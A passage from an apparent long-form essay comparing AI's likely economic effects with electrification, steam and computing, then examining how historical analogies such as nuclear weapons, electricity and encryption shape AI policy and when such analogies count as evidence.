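AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied a scenario published in 2025, shows how large the effect could become in theory. Its last step runs from an AI vastly better than the best human at AI research to one much better than people at every cognitive task. The forecast estimates that this step would take 95 years without AI's help, but under five months if research went 250 times faster. By AI Impacts' standard, that would nearly be a large jump, even if each model were only slightly better than the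 last. However, the forecast's 80% range for the 95-year figure runs from 2.4 years to a million years, so the estimate is very uncertain.

Feedback of this kind also changes what counts as a jump, because a jump is a departure from the expected curve. The size of naval ships had been following a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply towards a fixed date, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Against an exponential trend, it would have been about 400 years ahead. The hyperbola implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, but it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

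## How long did earlier general-purpose technologies take to change economies, and is AI on the same clock?

American factories began using electric motors in about 1883, but manufacturing did not become much more productive until the 1920s. Economists often cite this delay to explain how AI could improve quickly for years with little effect on national output. Whether AI will take as long depends on what delayed the gains from electricity and whether AI faces the same obstacles.

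### Motors on the old shafts

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed this history from what engineers and factory owners wrote at the time. In a typical steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

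Electric motors entered these factories in three arrangements:

- Line shaft drive. The owner put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts, belts and machines as they were. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
- Group drive. From the 1890s, some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off one department without stopping the others, or put workshops in separate wings.
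- Unit drive. Each machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared. A few firms did this before 1900, but it became the usual arrangement only after the First World War.

Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899. Their share was about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

Factories gained far more from rearranging their machines than from saving energy. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving came to less than 1% of the total cost. With unit drive, an owner could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could travel where the shafts had been, and more light reached the floor. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its building.

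In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from factories that had changed over, many of which described output rising by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Enthusiasts probably supplied many of these reports, but even half that gain would have been worth many times the fuel saving.

Engineers therefore knew about the benefit some twenty years before it showed up in national statistics. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to the old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them didn't pay. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines around motors, and cheap electricity was slow to arrive. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they bought the power for 57% of that capacity from utilities. Some customers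 also needed engineering advice, so in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering for free.

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about thirty years, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Thirteen of the 14 main groups of industries sped up, as one would expect if they all benefited from the same technology. But mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and hourly wages rose by 50 to 70% relative to prices in a decade, so employers had a new reason to use labour carefully. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, found that growth in motor capacity could account for about half of the acceleration.

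David (1990) made this history famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He pointed out that 1900 was about as long after Edison's first power stations as 1990 was after the first microprocessors. In a longer version of the paper, David (1989) remarked that people in 1900 might well have seen dynamos (electric generators) everywhere except in the economic statistics. He also warned that the analogy would have many limitations if taken very literally.

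### Steam was slower and computers were faster

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated how much steam engines and railways added to growth in output per worker in Britain. He counted both the effect of giving workers more of the new equipment and the savings as steam power and rail transport became cheaper. He compared the results with similar estimates for computers, software and telecommunications equipment in the United States.

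| Technology and period | Contribution to growth in labour productivity (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Steam, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam, 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam, 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| Steam, 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing, 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| Computing, 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| Computing, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam made almost no difference to British growth for sixty years after James Watt patented his engine in 1769, mainly because it was expensive. At a typical textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 by 1870. High-pressure engines burned much less coal, but they needed better boilers and became worthwhile for textile mills only in the 1840s. The Economist's *The AI boom* adds the economic historian Robert Allen's explanation that early industrialists lacked the money to build plants and machines,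 and had to save it from their profits.

Steam and electricity were slow for different reasons. Steam power had to become cheaper before most mills wanted it, whereas electric motors already offered large gains in 1901 to owners willing to rebuild their factories. AI has much less of steam's problem, because models are improving fast and keep getting cheaper to run. If AI is slow to affect the economy, the more likely reason is that businesses, like factory owners then, have to reorganize to benefit from it.

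Computers were also thought to be slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a puzzle now called the Solow paradox. American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

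The table makes this look less puzzling. Computing added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, which was half of the total and nearly twice what steam contributed at its peak. Overall growth was slow because the rest of the economy was doing badly. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) had already concluded that computing's contribution was fairly large before 1995. Crafts later suggested that the real paradox might be how much people had expected of computing.

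His method leaves out the gains that come from reorganising work, which were the largest gains from electric motors. He thought including them would probably make steam's effect look even later, but he couldn't tell how it would change the comparison with computers.

### When does the clock start?

The length of each delay depends on which invention starts the count. Crafts gives a lag of about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. In the published version of his paper, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), steam's greatest effect comes about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Counting from earlier inventions gives much longer delays:

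| Technology | Large effect on growth | Years from a late starting point | Years from an early starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | From about 1850 | 81 (Watt's patent, 1769) | 138 (Newcomen's engine, 1712) |
| Electricity | From about 1919 | 38 (Edison's power stations, 1881) | 98 (Faraday's first motor, 1821) |
| Computing | From about 1995 | 25 (the microprocessor, 1970) | 50 (ENIAC, 1945) |

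The delays get shorter in both columns, which is some reason to expect AI to be faster than computing. Kishtainy (*A New Industrial Revolution?*, 2025) also thinks AI's effects may arrive sooner than those of earlier general-purpose technologies, if computing is a guide. But three cases are too few to establish a trend, and historians picked the starting points after they knew which inventions mattered.

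For AI, the answer depends heavily on the starting date. Forty years from the release of GPT-3 in 2020 would be 2060, so AI would still be early in the process. Forty years from the 1956 meeting that founded the field was 1996, which would make AI's economic effects thirty years late.

### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may come from how productivity is measured. A firm that adopts a new technology often spends a lot of staff time on training, new procedures and reorganising data. This work is an investment, since it should raise output later, but national accounts miss most of it because nobody buys or sells the result. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this omission makes measured productivity too low at first and too high later.

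Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers to work out how the firm should use AI, and sales fall to $9 million a year. In the third year, all 100 are back at their usual jobs, and the new way of working raises sales to $10.8 million.

| | Sales | Work on the new methods, at cost | Measured output per employee | Output per employee including that work |
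|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0m | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Years 1 and 2 | $9.0m | $1.0m a year | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Year 3 | $10.8m | 0 | $108,000 | $108,000 |

Official figures would show a fall of 10% and then a rise of 20%, but the employees actually produced as much as ever in the first two years, and then 8% more. Even the 8% slightly overstates the improvement, because the firm now has $2 million worth of know-how that the accounts don't list, and some of the extra income is the return on it. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

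Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting such investments in computer hardware and software would put American total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. In the working paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. They also found that AI was already affecting the official figures slightly.

Some evidence for the dip comes from factories. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 Census Bureau data on early users of industrial AI, such as systems that inspect parts or predict breakdowns. Production suffered at first, but most firms later improved. These systems are very different from a general-purpose model, but installing them also meant changing how people worked.

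An enthusiast can explain away any disappointing figure as the bottom of the J-curve. A firm that wastes a tenth of its staff's time on a useless tool has the same results in the first two years as the firm in the example. Researchers can tell the two apart only by measuring what firms spend on reorganising and checking whether early adopters later pull ahead.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known case that AI will follow the older pattern. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates four steps that people often treat as one: researchers invent a method, such as the language model; companies turn it into products; people and firms decide to use the products; and they reorganise their work, rules and habits around them. The first two steps can be very fast, but the last two depend on how quickly people learn,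 organisations change and regulators are satisfied.

One of their examples comes from medicine. Many American hospitals installed a program made by the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it at one hospital system, it missed two-thirds of the cases. A hospital that has learned from this will want to test the next program on its own patients, which means waiting for enough of them to develop sepsis, however good the algorithm is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such caution wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

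They also distinguish between whether people use AI and how much they use it. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text or images, but most used it so seldom that it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) responded to the many readers who had taken "normal" to mean unimportant. Cars and social media were normal technologies too, they wrote, and their effects on society were large and hard to foresee. AI companions had already surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. Their central claim is that a long chain of causes lies between better AI and its effects on society, and that benefits and harms come when people deploy it. They believe this would hold even if AI began to improve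 itself, because many of the limits on what it can do lie outside the system.

The thesis doesn't depend on AI improving slowly, so readers who took disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025 as support for it had misunderstood it. For the same reason, the sharp rise in models' scores during 2026 doesn't refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to finish a book on their framework in late 2026.

In this form the thesis is hard to dispute. They call it a very weak claim and admit that it strikes many readers as almost a tautology. But a long chain of causes can still play out in only five years. A forecast of decades also requires assuming that the slow steps will stay as slow as they were for electricity.

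### Which delays still apply?

AI could change economies faster than electric motors did because it reaches users over networks and devices they already have, they can instruct it in ordinary language, and it may be able to do some of the reorganising itself.

| Cause of delay | Electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Many factories had to generate their own power | Most offices already have computers and internet connections |
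| Equipment | Toolmakers had to redesign their machines | Much business software assumes a person at a screen, though models can increasingly operate it |
| Existing investments | Steam-powered factories still worked | Old software, contracts and habits still work |
| Know-how | Engineers had to work out new layouts | Firms have to work out what to hand over and how to check it |

Early figures show AI's advantage in supply. In late 1886, four years after Edison began selling power, 250 of the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower were running in American cities. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after its release. Makrehchi similarly contrasts AI with nuclear technology, which needs rare materials and complex plants, whereas a model can be distributed as a file.

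Existing investments may also hold AI back less than they did electricity. Devine found that few manufacturers would write off equipment early, so utilities had more success with firms that were putting up new buildings. A new accounting firm can organise itself around AI from the start, and it needs far less money than a new factory did. Old firms would then have to adapt or lose customers. This route is slower in banking or medicine, where a newcomer needs a licence and the public's trust. Some banks also still depend on programs from the 1970s.

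The boldest claim is that AI can supply the know-how for reorganizing work. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that AI does more than raise productivity, because it can help prepare, carry out, monitor and verify economic activity. In 1905 a manufacturer in Detroit could borrow an engineer from the electricity company to redesign the workshop, but the electric motor itself could not help with the redesign. A firm today can ask a model to read its procedures, find duplicated steps and write software that connects two departments.

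How much time AI can save then depends on which of the remaining delays come from slow office work. If a company takes three months to decide on a new procedure because analysts are collecting figures, AI might cut that to a week. But if managers are disagreeing about whose staff will lose their jobs, more analysis may not help. Other delays are physical or legal. A trial of a heart drug has to last long enough for patients to benefit or fall ill, and an insurer may want years of claims data before it sets a price. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger for physical and legal delays than for delays that occur only because people have a great deal to read and write.

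### What the figures for 2026 show

ChatGPT's count of weekly users includes people who asked it a single question, so it measures access to AI more than how much AI has changed work. Firms have adopted AI more slowly. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from about 18% to about 22% over eight months spanning 2025 and 2026, during which the wording of the survey question stayed the same.

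That is about 6 percentage points a year. Electric motors went from 25% to 53% of factory power between 1909 and 1919, or 2.8 points a year, so AI appears to be spreading about twice as fast, but the two figures measure different things. A firm may count as a user of AI if one employee drafts letters with it, whereas the figure for motors is a share of all factory power. The closest equivalent for AI would be the share of working time or tasks that involve it, and by that measure AI might well be closer to where electricity was in 1899.

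Programming shows what can happen after a field adopts AI, because programmers adopted it early and their work leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

As with AI research, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the total gain. If writing code takes a share *c* of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%), then

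increase in the rate of releases = 1 ÷ ((1 − *c*) + *c* ÷ 2.8)

A 30% rise makes the rate 1.3 times what it was, which gives a *c* of about 0.36. The results would fit if writing code was a little over a third of the work and the rest was tasks such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. This is only an illustration, since 180% was the largest effect found and some of the extra code may have been of little use.

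*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of a J-curve, because firms have the tools but haven't yet developed good ways to specify and check what they want. If so, firms should release programs faster as they learn. Downloads could still stay flat, because better procedures don't give users more time to try new programs.

Time savings also don't always show up in economic data. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, combined surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers with official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but their earnings and recorded hours had not changed noticeably. The data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks, so they describe the first two years of chatbots better than the present.

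So far, the comparison with electrification fits AI better in the workplace than in the home. People have taken up AI far faster than factories took up electric motors, but firms are still at an early stage. In the one trade with good records, output has risen much less than activity. This evidence doesn't show how long the early stage will last. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power in 1899, and from that figure alone an observer couldn't have told whether they would take ten years or forty to become the main source.

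### Other histories than electrification

People who expect great things from AI like the story of electrification because it lets them see a slow start as a sign of rapid growth later. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, considers electrification a good example but warns against relying on it alone. He would give equal weight to two other booms, the one after the Second World War and the one that computing brought in the 1990s and 2000s.

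The computing boom ended disappointingly early. American output per hour grew by close to 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, but only about half that over the next fifteen years, despite the arrival of smartphones and cloud computing. Unmeasured investment doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. The gaps that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for 2004 and 2017 imply that official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year in between, far less than the fall of about 1.5 points. AI could likewise bring a real boom that ends within a decade, perhaps because it transforms the work that suits it and then has little effect on the rest.

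By Krugman's account, no radical new technology drove the post-war boom, yet productivity grew faster for longer than it did in the computer age. The economist Robert Gordon attributes much of that growth to the continuing spread of older inventions, especially electricity and the internal combustion engine. If he is right, the gains in factories in the 1920s were only the first large benefit of electricity, and its full effects on the economy took closer to ninety years than forty to appear.

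## How does the chosen comparison change what people expect and propose?

An investor who compares AI with electrification can accept years of poor productivity figures, because electric motors also took decades to make factories more productive. The comparison may have made the investor patient, or the investor may have already been hopeful and chosen the comparison because it fit. Most of the evidence that could distinguish between these explanations comes from surveys and experiments with Americans.

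### What the public compares AI with

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They recruited about 1,000 people a month for twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, through a website that pays people to take surveys. Each month's sample closely matched the national population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. After removing unusable answers, including some that looked like ChatGPT's, the researchers had about 11,800 metaphors. Software grouped these by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand until they had 20. These are some of them:

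| AI is like a … | Share of answers | Trend over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as a calculator or an engine | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Down |
| Assistant | 8% | Up |
| Robot | 8% | Up |
| Computer | 7% | Down |
| Teacher | 3% | Up |
| Friend | 2% | Up |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

None of the 20 groups is about electricity, print or nuclear weapons. Historical comparisons of that kind seem to come mainly from experts and officials, while most people compare AI with something they might use or someone they might know.

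Cheng and colleagues also used language software to score how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound. Human-like metaphors became 34% more common over the period and the warmth score rose by 41%, but the competence score fell by 8%.

Trust in AI and willingness to use it tended to be higher among people who compared it to a brain or a god, and much lower among those who called it a thief. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphor and its scores raised this to 21%.

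This is only an association, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Someone may trust AI because they think of it as a friend, or may call it a friend because it has been helpful. Scoring answers by their wording makes the problem worse. Someone who describes AI as a wise old friend with helpful advice has already expressed trust, so it isn't surprising that they report trust a few questions later. The scoring was also rough, rating "Shoddy thief" as warm.

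### Experiments that assign the comparison

Researchers can test whether a metaphor changes people's judgments by assigning metaphors at random. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), people planned a trip with a travel bot that was really a person. Beforehand, the researchers told some of them that the bot was modelled on a particular character, such as a "shrewd travel executive", and told others nothing. Participants rated the bot more highly if the metaphor had led them to expect less competence, presumably because it then exceeded their expectations. So a metaphor can change how people judge a system, though this result from a travel bot may not extend to public policy.

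The best-known experiment on metaphor and policy is about crime. Matthijs Maas describes it in *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), a review of 55 analogies for AI. In the 2011 experiment, people who read that crime was a "beast" leaned towards more policing, while those who read that it was a "virus" gave more weight to social causes. Most of the "virus" group still preferred law and order. Gerard Steen and two colleagues found no such effect in a 2014 follow-up, so the result may not be reliable.

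For AI itself, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that describing the technology in human terms made little or no difference to readers' views. In the study, 718 people read articles about language models or about the software that recommends films and products. Half of the articles used human terms, such as saying that models "think", and the other half avoided them.

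Another 97 people read warnings about AI, including a sentence suggesting that it may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they took a darker view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was very strong, with the answers about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't. But Hou and colleagues did not test the same warnings without the nuclear comparison, so its contribution is unknown.

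The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closer to testing whether metaphors change support for policies. The institute, which advises campaigners on wording, ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. Some participants read a short message, for instance that AI amplifies the biases in society, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions, including some about their support for policies to prevent harm from AI. This design has a similar weakness, because any increase in support could come from learning that AI can be biased rather than from the image of an amplifier. To isolate the metaphor's effect, the control group would need to read the same information in plain words.

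There is good evidence that metaphors for AI correlate with attitudes toward it, and some evidence that a metaphor can change how people rate a product. There is hardly any evidence that a historical comparison alone changes which AI policies people support.

### What policy writers take from nuclear weapons

The nuclear comparison is one of the most influential among people who write about policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

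These works usually justify the comparison on the grounds that nuclear technology and AI both came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to rival powers and could do harm on a global scale. They also concede large differences. States controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies lead in AI. AI also changes faster than international institutions do.

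The difference they stress most is in monitoring and verification, which means checking that everyone is keeping an agreement. Nuclear inspectors look for physical things, such as enriched uranium, test explosions and missiles. A trained AI model is a file that people can copy, and it is hard to tell from outside a data centre what the computers are doing. Mauricio Baker, one of the writers Hatz reviews, is more hopeful. He argues that the difficulties may shrink to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments concentrate on computer chips and develop verification methods in time.

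Several authors note that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to unite governments. But the Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* says the usual story about Hiroshima is "too simple". In that story, the shock of the bombings persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The dates support the paper's criticism. The United States at first tried to keep the technology to itself, the IAEA began work only in 1957, and the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons dates from 1968. An AI disaster might therefore not produce a treaty quickly either.

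Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, and identifies three uses:

- It supplies concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted "mutual assured destruction" into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power holds back from seeking dominance through AI because rivals could sabotage its data centres.
- It supplies warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it, by one account because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. A plan for AI that fixes one country's lead in place may fail for the same reason.
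- It makes bold ideas respectable. If serious people once proposed an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, others can propose one for AI without seeming absurd.

This is persuasive for ideas and warnings, but a proposal to copy a part of the nuclear system that works still depends on AI being similar in the respect that made that part work. Hatz's sample may also favour the comparison, because it includes only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, and writers who think the comparison is useless had little reason to write such works.

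### If chips are not like uranium

Cullen O'Keefe's proposal "Chips for Peace" (2024) depends on a similarity between AI and nuclear technology. It is modelled on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. In Hatz's summary, member countries would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share the benefits widely, and together keep essential inputs, above all advanced chips, from non-members.

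The proposal to govern AI through chips compares them to uranium. A nuclear bomb needs material that few countries can produce, and an advanced AI model needs large numbers of chips that few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues, who made the fullest case for the proposal, admit two weaknesses in the comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. And once somebody has trained a model, its weights can leak or be published, so other people can run it without repeating the training. Nuclear technology has no close parallel to this, since a stolen bomb can't be copied.

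Chips also differ from uranium because the quantity needed keeps falling. By the estimates described earlier, better methods cut the computation needed for a given result three- or fourfold each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then at the lower rate, the number of the same chips needed to train an equally capable model in three years is

100,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 3,700

A country that can't get 100,000 chips may well be able to get 3,700. The controls would still keep it behind the leaders, who would have advanced further, but would only delay its access to any particular dangerous ability.

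If the comparison fails in this way, members could still regulate AI at home, which needs only national law. They could also still share the benefits, though outsiders would have less reason to join if they could get capable models anyway. But the joint restriction on chips, the part of the proposal meant to stop dangerous AI from spreading, would be much less useful.

If there is no physical input to control, AI looks more like encryption, the software that scrambles messages. Vermeer (2024) recounts in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that American export controls ultimately failed to stop encryption methods and programs from spreading.

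### AI as electricity and AI as a weapon

Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI lists what each analogy draws policymakers' attention to. Comparing AI to electricity directs them to its use across industries, its effects on capital and labour, and inequality, while comparing it to a weapon directs them to how it spreads, whether anyone can trace it, and terrorism. Maas does not say which laws follow, but an official who thinks of electricity is likely to favour technical standards that develop with experience, as wiring codes did. One who thinks of weapons is likely to want developers to hold a licence before they build anything, and treaties to stop other countries from racing ahead.

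In the early 20th century, American states set up commissions to control what electricity companies charged, which is more regulation than many people who call AI the new electricity would accept. Nuclear power stations, which also supply the electricity grid, need licences. A comparison with electricity could therefore support strict rules for the few companies that train the largest models and light rules for everybody who uses them.

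Vermeer asks what kind of AI each precedent would suit, which is the reverse of how most people use analogies. He doesn't consider electricity, and the closest precedent he does consider is the internet, which grew through open standards.

| Precedent | AI that would suit it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Could cause serious, widespread harm, takes great resources to build, and has physical parts that governments can monitor |
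| The internet | Poses minimal risks |
| Genetic engineering | Is easy to obtain but could be very dangerous |
| Encryption | Mainly a warning against relying on control of software |

In the 1970s, genetic engineering researchers paused some experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. The pause worked partly because there were few researchers and they agreed about the risks. In 2018, however, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited in violation of his country's regulations.

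Sorting AI by its characteristics is more careful than arguing about what AI "is", but it assumes the kinds of AI can be kept apart. General-purpose models make that difficult, since the model that drafts a lease may also be able to help somebody break into a computer network. Regulators could apply standards to drafting leases and still require a licence for the model itself, so they may not have to choose between treating AI like electricity and treating it like weapons.

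### Which comes first, the comparison or the policy?

In court, each side chooses a comparison that supports the outcome it already wants. The Institute for Law & AI review describes lawsuits in which plaintiffs accused the makers of image generators of copyright infringement. The plaintiffs' lawyers called the models "sophisticated collage tools", which implies copying. Defenders of the models compared them to an art inspector who measures every picture, implying that the models study images rather than copy them.

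Campaigners can choose their comparisons just as deliberately. Researchers at the FrameWorks Institute first listed the tasks a message had to accomplish, then looked for metaphors to suit. They tried steroids, a telescope, a rigged game and an amplifier. The institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates to say that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" injustice.

Critics suspect something similar of the nuclear comparison. Making Science Public (2024) quotes one who says that regulation inspired by nuclear weapons won't stop people from building powerful AI but will protect technology companies from competition. Even if this critic is right, that doesn't show why anyone chose the comparison, because people can sincerely believe an argument that benefits them.

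Members of the public may simply repeat comparisons they have come across. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that people who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI both as social progress and as a Pandora's box. This shows that exposure matters, but it doesn't rule out motivated choice, because hopeful and fearful people who each took from the news only what suited their opinions would together produce the same pattern.

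The Rockefeller Foundation uses Vietnam to warn against simple metaphors for AI, since Vietnam differed from both Munich in 1938 and Korea in 1950. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong asked whether such comparisons had guided American leaders in 1965 or only helped them justify what they had already decided. He found that officials used the comparison with Korea in private, where they had less need to persuade the public. It also helped to explain why they chose gradual escalation over a heavier attack, since they remembered that China had entered the Korean War. This suggests that the comparison influenced how they fought the war and wasn't only a way to justify it.

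Nobody seems to have done the same for AI, and most of the private records are not yet open. Researchers could already test part of the question by randomly assigning people to argue for licensing AI or for leaving it unregulated, and then recording which historical comparisons they choose. A more demanding test would show people who already favour a comparison that it supports a policy they dislike. Those who had reasoned from the comparison should at least reconsider the policy, while those who had chosen it to suit their views should replace it with another.

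## When does a historical comparison count as evidence?

A comparison chosen to suit a policy may still be a good one. Whether it supports the conclusion depends on how the past case and AI are alike, and counting similarities is a poor way to judge that. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that every resemblance makes the conclusion a little more probable, unless we know the resemblance to be irrelevant. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which resemblances are irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an extreme example of an irrelevant resemblance. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to infer that lines of the same length do.

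### Two tests from philosophy

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, proposed a stricter test in 1966. It begins by sorting properties into three groups: those the source and target share, those they don't share, and those the source has but the target may or may not have. The economist John Maynard Keynes had introduced terms for these groups in 1921. An analogy concludes that the target has a property from the third group. For example, Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have living things because, like the Earth, they go round the Sun, turn on an axis and obey gravity.

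Hesse then set three requirements:

- The source and target have some observable features in common.
- In the source, a causal relation connects the shared features with the one inferred.
- Nobody has shown that the target lacks the essential properties and causes.

Reid's argument is weak on the causal requirement because he listed similarities without explaining how they produce life. Physicists' model of heat as a fluid illustrates the last requirement. The amount of a fluid stays the same as it flows, and in Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat doesn't behave this way.

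Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry and has his own theory, thinks Hesse's requirements are on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Since pointed metal attracts electricity, he guessed correctly that it would attract lightning too, although he knew of no cause linking this property to the other twelve.

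Bartha's own test, from 2010, has two conditions. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the inferred one in the source, for example by causation, mathematical proof or strong correlation. Second, there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. Similarities and differences that have no bearing on the connection don't affect the strength of the argument. For example, the fact that electricity flows through wires and AI doesn't would weaken an analogy between them only if the wires were relevant to the conclusion.

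An argument can pass these tests and still leave its conclusion far from certain. The encyclopedia notes that "plausible" may mean either that a claim is fairly probable or only that it deserves investigation. Franklin was arguing for the second, and ended his list with "Let the experiment be made." Forecasters often treat an analogy that only justifies investigation as if it showed that the conclusion was probable.

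### "Electricity took decades to raise productivity, so AI will"

The inference from electricity to AI is a good one to test, because historians know a lot about the source.

| | Electricity in factories | AI in firms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Many industries could use it, and early users fitted it into their old ways of working | The same |
| Not shared | It supplied power, and needed new machines and often new buildings | It also supplies know-how, and runs on computers most offices already have |
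| Not yet known for AI | Large gains in productivity came decades after the first motors | ? |

An argument from historical comparison has to include a cause for the pattern, and "general-purpose technologies take decades" only restates it. The best candidate for the cause is reorganisation. Factories got most of their gains by rearranging machines around electric motors, and these gains came late because owners put off the change while their old plant still worked.

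This connection is fairly strong in the historical case, but Paul David estimated that electric motors could account for only about half of the acceleration in productivity. If the other half had different causes, the delay before productivity accelerated might have been longer or shorter without those causes.

For AI, there is some evidence that the same connection holds. Programmers with AI produced far more code but only somewhat more finished software, as one would expect if firms still had to change how they plan, test and approve it. But several things could break the connection:

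- AI might become able to do an employee's whole job within the firm's existing procedures, so that the firm gains without reorganising.
- AI might do much of the reorganising itself.
- New firms designed around AI might take customers from old firms before the old ones have changed.

None of these has clearly happened across a whole economy, so a modest form of the analogy passes both tests. It supports the claim that productivity gains will lag behind adoption for as long as firms need to reorganise. It gives much less support to the claim that the lag will last decades. The historical lag was that long partly because steam-powered factories remained worth using and utilities took a long time to supply cheap power, and nobody has shown that anything holding AI back lasts as long.

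Researchers could check the causal link by comparing firms that redesign their work around AI with similar firms that only buy subscriptions. If both groups gained equally, the gains would not depend on reorganisation, and the comparison with electricity would no longer be a reason to expect a delay.

### Do analogies improve forecasts?

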